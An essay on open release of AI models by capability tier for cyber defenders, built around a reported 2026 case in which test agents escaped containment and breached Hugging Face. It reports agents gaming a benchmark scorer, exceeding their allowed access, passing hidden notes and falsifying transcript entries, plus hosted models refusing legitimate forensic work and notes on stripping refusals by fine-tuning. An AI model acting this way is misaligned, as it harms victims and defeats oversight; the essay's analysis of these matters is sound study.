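# Open Release of AI Models by Capability Tier: Sharing Models, Tools and Traces with Cyber Defenders

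## What can be released, and to whom

Open release by capability tier is a policy that sets how freely a developer may share an artificial intelligence (AI) model according to the model's measured ability. The developer can release a model with no dangerous skills to everyone, but releases one that can break into well-protected computers to fewer people or with more controls. The policy is hardest to apply in cybersecurity, because defenders want the same models that intruders want. Defenders also ask for security tools that use those models and for records of attacks by AI systems.

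### Weights, and who holds them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by running its input through a long series of calculations. The numbers used in those calculations are called parameters, or weights. Training, which is very expensive, sets their values, and they hold what the model has learned. The weights are stored as files. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with the files and powerful enough computers can run the model.

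A hosted model stays on its provider's servers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can monitor, refuse or withdraw their use. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain that "open source" traditionally covers code, data and methods too. Many developers who call a model open keep back the training data, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This hardly limits misuse, since adapting the model is enough. Licence terms also offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

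Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or let its provider block them. Hosted models can have several layers. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about its GPT-6 Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that screen for abuse), and later detection and disruption of malicious users. When the weights are released, only the trained refusals come with them. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the outside filters and remove the refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Özcan and colleagues say this requires minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident.

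The developer cannot then repair the damage. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has long held that a company can withdraw a product but not a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Safeguards on hosted models also fail. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. But a provider that notices such a failure in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once.

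### The steps between closed and open

There are several levels of access to a model, and at most of them users reach it through a hosted service. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the decisive boundary at the public release of the weights.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
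| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Change, lock away or delete the model |
| Restricted access | Customers whom the provider has vetted | Monitor and block use, close single accounts |
| Early access | Selected users, before everyone else | The same, and also delay the public launch |
| General hosted access | Anyone with an account | Monitor use, update filters, shut the service down |
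| Weights with safeguards | Anyone with the hardware | Publish a better version, while old copies stay in circulation |
| Weights without safeguards | Anyone with the hardware, who has no refusals to remove | The same |

OpenAI runs restricted access through a programme called Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards that suit defensive work. Daybreak Red gives them models with special security training, for authorised research and testing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports OpenAI's test results for requests for advanced cyber work, such as chaining attacks together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of these requests, and the Daybreak Blue version responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is Sol with further training and is available only through Red, responded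 to 95%. The models share a common base, so most of that gap probably reflects permission rather than skill. A defender on the Blue level therefore gets barely more help with this kind of work than a member of the public.

A defender-first window gives selected defenders access to a model before the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works along these lines. Vetted organisations get early use of Anthropic's cyber models to find and fix security flaws, but never receive the weights.

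The bottom two rows of the table are more similar than they look, because a model published with refusals becomes available without them as soon as one capable person removes them and posts the result.

### Agents, traces and the work of defence

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and given a goal. It chooses an action, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next, sometimes for hours without human intervention. An agent trace is the step-by-step record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results.

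Whoever runs an AI agent can keep its whole trace, while the victim of an attack sees much less. Hugging Face, which runs a central online library of open models, suffered an AI-driven break-in in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an action log of more than 17,000 events, but the company could not tell which model had produced them. This is why people ask the companies behind agents to share traces. One proposal, trace escrow, is to deposit traces with an independent custodian, who would give specified people access under specified conditions.

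Cyber defenders do several jobs. They look for flaws in software, called vulnerabilities, and test systems with the owner's permission to find weak points before attackers do. They write fixes, called patches, and check that each patch fixes the flaw. Rollout means getting a patch installed on the systems that need it, and the patch's author seldom controls all of those. Defenders also watch for intrusions, and when one succeeds they investigate what the intruder touched, which passwords to replace and whether a way back in remains. Containment covers measures that limit who can use a capability and how far an attack or an agent can spread, including both withholding a model and cutting an infected server off from its network.

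The ability to find software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. In late 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. According to the company's figures in NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of these were previously unknown. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner never intended. Defenders write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, judge how serious it is and check that the patch stops it. Attackers can use the same code to break in. OpenAI sent 304 critical Linux findings to the kernel's maintainers, with proposed patches. Until a machine receives the patch, the exploit still works on it, regardless of who wrote it or why.

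### Capability tiers

A capability tier is a band of measured ability, such as skill at cyberattack, that determines how a model may be released. Many AI companies include such tiers in their safety policies, promising certain protections if a model crosses a threshold. Zhang found that nearly all the published policies include a threshold for offensive cyber skill.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, which concern severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

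A model is Critical if it meets either of two harder conditions. The first is that, with tools and without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (which use flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI says High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

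OpenAI requires security controls for a model at the High level, and safeguards against misuse before releasing it externally. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified what protections would be sufficient.

The Critical tier delayed the release of Astra, the first model to reach it, and set conditions on that release, but did not forbid it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the rating. By then it also judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with a group of testers getting the most advanced cyber functions first.

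OpenAI bases a model's tier on more than one score. For Astra, it combined benchmarks with expert trials. In one trial, the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, which is meant to confine hostile code, and ran commands on the computer itself. Higher-tier models do score higher. On ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, GPT-5.6-Cyber (rated High) reached 32.1%, Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber (both rated Critical) 48.5%, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee. The company can also change the rules, and Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that it was doing so.

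A tier describes only the model, but the harm a release adds, called its marginal risk, also depends on what people can already do without it. Marginal risk is low where a substitute exists, meaning another model or route that gives an actor about the same capability. Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which evaluators find hard to establish.

The offence-defence balance compares how much harm a gain in capability lets attackers do with how much it lets defenders prevent. OpenAI says it worries that High models could upset this balance by automating existing kinds of attack and multiplying their number. Zhang argues that attackers have a structural advantage because they need only one working exploit, while defenders have to guard every way in. The counterargument is that wide access lets more researchers audit systems and find weaknesses together.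 Zhang cites early polling in which experts lean towards offence benefiting more, at least in the short term, but this polling records predictions rather than measured effects.

### July 2026

These ideas came together within about two weeks. Over a weekend in mid-July an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, the day Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out the intrusion while running with reduced refusals. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym when they escaped their closed environment through an unknown flaw and searched Hugging Face's database for the test's solutions. Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had meanwhile led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility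 of a crackdown on Chinese AI. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies responded with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to promote open-weight models. Microsoft later counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories. On 25 July Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help defenders, according to The Indian Express. On 27 July Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. The same day Anthropic, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the most prominent holdout from the letter, said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

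Delangue and the letter's signatories hold that open models and traces help defenders. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the signatories' argument that a broad community can examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, while a few closed models become single points of failure. The claim depends on defenders being able to use what they receive, and doing so soon enough.

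In Anthropic's statement, Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His doubt rests on a more general claim that capability which grows without containment strengthens attack as well as defence. How much each side gains depends on how fast fixes reach machines compared with how fast exploits do.

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety, and Anthropic takes a similar position in calling for testing. Both would base openness on measured capability, which works only if the measurements are reliable. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who warned Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

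## Why defenders want models and tools they can run themselves

Supporters of open models for cyber defence often cite Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in. When hosted models refused to analyse the attack, the company completed the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. It described the work briefly in its disclosure of 16 July 2026 and at length in a technical timeline on 27 July.

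### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and were active for four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. About 17,600 of their actions were recovered, according to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT services company noze, reports that 44% of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July.

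Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, which helped it notice the intrusion from a connection between several alerts. But noze reports that several layers of the company's security had produced warnings during the attack, and nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days before the security team shut them out.

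The victim of a break-in usually has only its own logs to work from. While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face also recovered part of the agent's log from an outside computer the agent had used as a base. Staff then matched those entries with records from their own systems.

The first attempt to analyse this material failed because the providers' safeguards blocked the analysts' requests. The analysts had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers on 16 July, but its timeline identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to both noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

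Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June. It ran a version with the weights stored at lower precision, which needs less hardware. Agents using the model rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The intruder had scrambled much of its traffic, and the model helped the team decode most of it. Decoding recovered four times as many secrets, such as passwords and access keys, as a plain search of the logs had. This matters because an intruder can keep using any stolen key that the responders fail to replace. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

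Some accounts give GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face did in its disclosure. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company used it to detect the attack. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing in the online journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), wrote that it defused the danger. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis, which established what had happened. The alert-sorting system detected the attack, and the company does not say which model that system uses. Staff ended the intrusion by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the credentials.

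### Four claimed advantages

Self-hosting means running a model on one's own computers. Its supporters claim that a self-hosted model won't refuse requests, keeps incident data in-house, costs less, and can be ready before a crisis. The Hugging Face case provides good evidence for some of these claims but none for the others.

The case for models that defenders can run themselves is strongest on refusals. Hosted models blocked legitimate work during an emergency, and GLM-5.2 did that work instead. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter to readers from DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar experience outside an emergency. The writer's team asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the task to a less capable model.

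But neither case is a controlled comparison. Hugging Face found that GLM-5.2 did not refuse the work and was good enough at it. It did not run the same logs through an unrestricted hosted model and compare the results, so it could not tell which model would have analyzed them better. Refusals are also the provider's choice. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber suggests that a provider can remove most refusals without releasing any weights.

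The case also supports the claim about data, with a qualification. Hugging Face says that no attacker data, including the credentials in it, left its environment while GLM-5.2 did the analysis. But its first attempt used hosted models, and a provider has to receive a request before its filters can block it, so some attack material had presumably already gone to at least one outside company. Hugging Face calls the privacy a second benefit, and it seems to have been a by-product of the switch, since the company was willing to use hosted models at first.

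Hugging Face did not publish what the analysis cost, and it has more computing hardware and more expertise in running models than most victims of a cyberattack. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be useful to a firm without an expensive server, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four small desktop machines, but nobody in the exchange gave measurements. A hospital or a town council would have to buy the hardware, learn to run the model and maintain both for an emergency that might never come. For an organisation that rarely needs the model, paying a provider per request could easily be cheaper.

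Hugging Face was caught unprepared, so it advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. noze also suggests that the incident plan name the model to use when the usual one refuses, and that staff test it beforehand. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise advises against assuming that incident-response tools in general will work on real attack material.

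An approved account with a hosted provider also helps defenders prepare, but someone else can take it away. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak. A defender relying on either model could have lost access through no fault of their own. Weights on a local disk don't carry that risk. This seems a better argument for self-hosting than cost, and it applies to any organisation that cannot tolerate an interruption.

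Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, which many people who cite the case leave out. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, cited the case to argue that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. That argument would justify looser refusals on hosted models, but it does not by itself justify publishing model weights.

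### The general argument, and who makes it

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter on Microsoft's site, argues that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It says open models give more teams that ability, so more of them can find and fix flaws. The signatories add that closed models are not inherently safe, since they too can be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They concede that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

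Defenders can use a model of comparable ability without downloading it, if a provider gives them permission to use it fully. To establish that defenders need downloadable models, the signatories would have to show that such permission cannot reach enough defenders, or cannot reach them quickly enough. The Hugging Face case is some evidence of that, but the letter contains none.

The letter also cites open-source software, where transparency has often proved more secure than secrecy, but open-weight models differ in an important way. People who run open-source software have every reason to install a fix because a flaw endangers them, whereas a missing safeguard in an open-weight model endangers other people. Researchers may well discover the weakness sooner because the weights are public, but they cannot make someone who is misusing the model switch to a safer version, and that person has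 no reason to.

The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. This works for a hosted model, since the provider can respond once someone demonstrates a harm. It is harder to apply to open weights, because no one can withdraw the model after its release, even if someone then demonstrates a harm.

Williamson supports a similar policy for a different reason. He assumes that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models whatever the rules, so the only open question is whether defenders will have them too. He argues that restrictions would at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind. He also cites the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who thinks AI will probably end up helping defenders more than attackers. The argument is reasonable for well-resourced attackers, but it has little bearing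 on others, and a delay can be useful if defenders use it to install fixes. Williamson also concludes from the Hugging Face case that AI defence matches AI offence when guardrails do not interfere. That conclusion is too strong, because the attack lasted more than four days and the intruder reached the test solutions it was looking for.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, often takes the same side for a different reason. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security), he observes that hacking used to require skill, and that the long process of learning dangerous skills in any profession also teaches its norms. AI gives people the ability without the training. He expects providers' guardrails to fail in the long run because people will share smaller open models that have none. Having providers report malicious users would help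 for a few months at best. Developers also can't remove the dangerous knowledge without removing what defenders need.

Schneier concludes that defenders must use AI too, but he does not argue for releasing weights. If anything, his worry about unskilled people with powerful tools is a reason for caution about doing so. His prediction also rests on the claim that small open models, especially several working together, are already as good as the leading hosted ones, and he gives no measurements for this in the essay. If small open models are still some way behind, guardrails on the best hosted models are more effective than he thinks.

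Many of these advocates have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains from every additional model people use. The first 25 signatories included Dell and IBM, which sell computing equipment, and CrowdStrike, a security company. Cloud providers and more security vendors joined later. Hugging Face, which supplied the movement's best example, depends on open models for its whole business. In September, Nvidia, one of the movement's leaders, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

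Commercial interest is a reason to check the claims, but it doesn't make them false. Hugging Face's statement in favour of safeguards on hosted models is more credible because it ran against the company's commercial interest. Google and OpenAI signed although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic, which did not sign, also sells closed models, so its caution fits its interests too. Its models were also the ones that refused to help Hugging Face's analysts.

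### Published tools

A security tool here means the software around a model that selects what the model examines, runs its commands and checks its results. The best-documented examples come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025 and was run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven finalist teams built systems to find flaws in open-source software and patch them without human help.

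These systems combine language models with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to make it fail. They look for suspicious code and try to produce an input that triggers the suspected flaw. A failure confirms the flaw. They then write a patch, rebuild the program and check that the same input no longer causes the failure and that the program still works normally.

For the final, DARPA planted flaws in real programs. By its count, the finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of these. The average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA wanted the systems published as open source, and four of the seven were available when it announced the results.

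An attacker can use the same code. At $152 a task, the price would deter hardly anyone, and an attacker can stop once the system has found a flaw and save the expense of patching it. Turning an input that crashes a program into an exploit that takes control of a computer still takes much more work. Defenders benefit more from the patching step, since a tested patch is useful to a maintainer and of little value to an intruder. They can also run the tool before they publish a new version of their software, while an outsider often sees the code only afterwards. If maintainers do this consistently, the flaws left for attackers who run the same tool will mostly be ones it missed earlier.

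That advantage disappears where nobody maintains the software, or where a patch exists but users haven't installed it. In those cases, the published tool helps attackers find flaws that will stay open. On balance, it seems right to me to publish tools like these mainly for software with active maintainers, who can run them first.

Defenders who use a published tool may still depend on a model they don't control. Most of the finalists' systems relied on hosted models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a tool that relies on a hosted model is subject to that model's refusals. The project review that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol declined was requested through coding tools that work this way. Attackers can also use tools built for legitimate research. Hugging Face said on 16 July that its intruder's software appeared to build on a security research framework.

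Nvidia wants models and tools to advance together. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies. Axios reports that the alliance calls for open research and for regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia accepts that people can strip the safeguards from open models and use the models for cyberattacks, but says closed systems carry such risks too and that the risks need managing everywhere. That is true, but a provider can cut off a user only if it hosts the model.

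### Emergency access for responders

Critics of open release can answer the Hugging Face case by arguing that a provider could verify that a person is responding to a real attack and temporarily lift refusals on their account. The responder would get a stronger model than the open one, and the provider could monitor its use and keep the weights private.

In July this help came too late. OpenAI announced on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended, that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. By the time OpenAI's staff made contact, Hugging Face had already begun to reconstruct the attack with open models. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the case is also a poor guide to how fast an ordinary applicant would get access. The models that had refused were Anthropic's, and Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no request to Anthropic for an exemption. The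 case therefore does not show whether a well-run emergency service would have worked.

The Hugging Face intrusion suggests what an emergency access service would need. The agents did the largest part of their work on a Saturday, so an office that approves applications only on weekdays would have missed it. Checking identity would also be difficult. The intruder held stolen Hugging Face credentials and had got into the company's internal network, so a message from a genuine company account would have proved very little. A provider would need a contact it had verified before the attack, through a channel the intruder could not reach. Emergency access would then start to look like a standing programme with advance registration.

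Smaller organisations are less likely to have registered. *When a frontier AI model breaks the law, who is accountable*, by the security vendor Forescout, points out that attackers can switch to another model or provider when one refuses them, while defenders, often in the middle of an incident, may have only one realistic route to advanced AI. Clément Delangue told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

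Even with instant approval, the responder would still be sending stolen credentials and details of the breach to an outside company. Here that company might have been OpenAI, whose models had carried out the intrusion, though nobody at Hugging Face knew it yet. A victim could reasonably object to giving its evidence to the party responsible, but OpenAI might have recognised its own agents in the logs and identified the source sooner.

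Emergency access could deal with refusals, and with readiness if responders register in advance, but it cannot keep the evidence in-house. A sensible defender would want both an approved hosted account and a local model as a fallback. GLM-5.2 was already public when Hugging Face needed it, so the case is a good argument for keeping similar models available. It is a much weaker argument for publishing the weights of a more dangerous model, because the analysts managed without one.

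### The request for computing power

A model that is free to download still needs expensive machines to run on. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, which would have helped Hugging Face's community with that expense. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he wanted computing power rather than cash and was not suing.

OpenAI's incident page contains no such commitment, in either the original post or the updates of 28 July, 29 July and 26 August. The company offered Hugging Face access to its models and help with the investigation. That is useful to one victim, but Delangue wanted a whole community to have the means to run and improve models that OpenAI does not control.

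## What agent traces give to defenders and to attackers

Delangue asked OpenAI for computing power and for the traces of the agents that had broken into his company. Some of the information in agent traces is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

### What a trace contains and how defenders use it

Besides the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs, a trace records the errors it met and, if several agents worked together, the messages between them. The Hugging Face attack left a great deal of this material. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files that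 the agents left for one another on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems.

Defenders can turn the commands in a trace into detection rules, which make a monitoring system raise an alert when a pattern appears. A victim can write such rules from its own logs, but those logs begin when the attacker arrives. A trace also covers the attacker's preparation, so a rule based on it may catch the next attack earlier.

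Outputs show which systems answered the agent and what they returned, so they can reveal victims who have not noticed a breach. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI searched the records of billions of past agent runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the search found an agent that had been asked to research medical spending and had broken into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, about four weeks later, and then it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

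Stolen credentials in the records can also connect two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. In its technical report, OpenAI describes these matches as the evidence that linked the two incidents.

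The reasoning in a trace helps defenders learn how agents typically behave. OpenAI first said that its agents had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to the ExploitGym test. METR's researchers, who could read the reasoning, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. In their view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had got by cheating. The commands alone would probably have fitted either explanation.

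The transcripts also pointed to a cause. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of the test's tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%. Any company that runs agents can check for impossible tasks and watch the agents that get stuck on them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep such information, including reasoning and tool use, and give it to investigators on request.

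Errors in a trace show which defences worked. In one case from OpenAI's report, an agent obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face server, but the system refused its attempt to use them for wider access, a limit Hugging Face would want to keep. The messages between agents show how quickly a discovery spreads. METR told Forlini that after one agent found a way to obtain files, hundreds of others were using it within hours. A defender who finds one stolen key in use should therefore expect many intruders at once.

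A complete trace also makes a good test case. OpenAI replayed the recorded incident through its new monitoring system, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but not very surprising, since OpenAI built the system with this incident in mind. A live case in September, when a model in training reached the internet, is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Only OpenAI could run the replay because only it had the full trace, which other companies would need to test their own monitors in the same way.

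Defenders can also train models on traces, for example to sort alerts or to recognise an agent at work. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues) proposes AI systems that sort alerts, a standard format for model providers to report attacks by agents, and an exchange where model and cloud providers would cooperate on detecting them. It also proposes decoy systems that attract autonomous attackers and record what they do. Decoys would give defenders commands and errors without any help from AI companies, though the agent's reasoning would stay with whoever ran it.

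Traces can be wrong or incomplete, however. METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. An investigator should compare a trace with the victim's logs where possible, since an agent that can alter one may not be able to alter both.

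### The request to publish, and OpenAI's answers

Others had asked for more before Delangue did. By 24 July Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted the company to share far more detail, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Schulman asked whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking and how it rationalised its behaviour, questions that a summary of the commands could not answer.

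Delangue posted his own request the next day, after meeting OpenAI executives, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The Next Web quotes him as wanting the traces released "so the entire research community can study what happened". On 6 August, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) described the request as one for "redacted" traces. The word is Forlini's, not a quotation, so Delangue may have narrowed his request or meant redacted traces from the start. The difference is large because unredacted traces would have exposed his own company's systems.

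OpenAI answered that it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. On 29 July it added that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. It did not promise to publish the traces. The Next Web suggests that publishing them would show competitors in detail how OpenAI's systems behave without guardrails. METR's report gives this some support, because OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the report to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. Traces could also help anyone suing the company.

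Delangue then called for a legal duty to disclose cyberattacks by agents, in a CBS interview described in The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. He also wants companies to be required to publish traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But that duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the main model in this attack was an internal research model that never did.

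Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents". LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" that the breach triggered any mandatory disclosure. Even if it did, reporting an incident to a regulator discloses much less than publishing a trace.

OpenAI does not appear to have released the traces to the public as of December 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November it signed agreements giving four outside organisations, including METR, access to some of its internal systems and training data. More people can therefore inspect its models, but Delangue's research community still has nothing to study. California sued OpenAI the same month. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that cites NBC News, the complaint alleges that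 OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators and made only 27 public. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company, and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents, so some of the traces may eventually emerge in court.

### Three accounts of the same attack

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. On 25 September, outside researchers published a third account, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, written without access to OpenAI's records.

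| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Swarm traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the material | OpenAI | OpenAI, which added more when the researchers pointed out gaps | The researchers, from what agents had left on public websites |
| Scope | May to July, including attacks on OpenAI's own systems | Mostly 7 to 13 July, and seven agreed questions | More than 80,000 pieces of attack code and data |
| What was missing | The prompt, all code and nearly all agent messages | Most raw reasoning and some details of the main model | Credentials, personal data, details of Hugging Face's systems, anything not yet decoded |
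| What outsiders could check | Very little, apart from companies with their own logs | Three researchers could read the transcripts, but their readers could not | Anyone could download the redacted data and repeat the analysis |

OpenAI's report has the widest scope. It begins with agents leaving notes for one another in May, and it counts the damage at Hugging Face, where agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It also admits that staff investigated an alert on 27 June and decided not to stop the test, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. These embarrassing admissions make the account more believable, but readers cannot test the rest. Forlini noticed that the report omits the prompt researchers gave the agents. METR's report partly fills this gap by stating that the instructions allowed only one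 specified flaw per task and warned that other approaches would fail.

METR's investigation shows how much the choice of material can matter. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen this way would contain many attackers and few agents that read the message board but stayed out of the attack. After the researchers noted that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers then ran a check that would have been impossible with only a published summary. They picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to its author, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

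The researchers' access was limited. According to Redwood Research, the agreed questions did not cover the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the final text. The researchers had six days on site, far too few to read the transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that the agents had misled them. Publishing the transcripts would let other people repeat the work with different models, which is probably the best scientific argument for Delangue's request.

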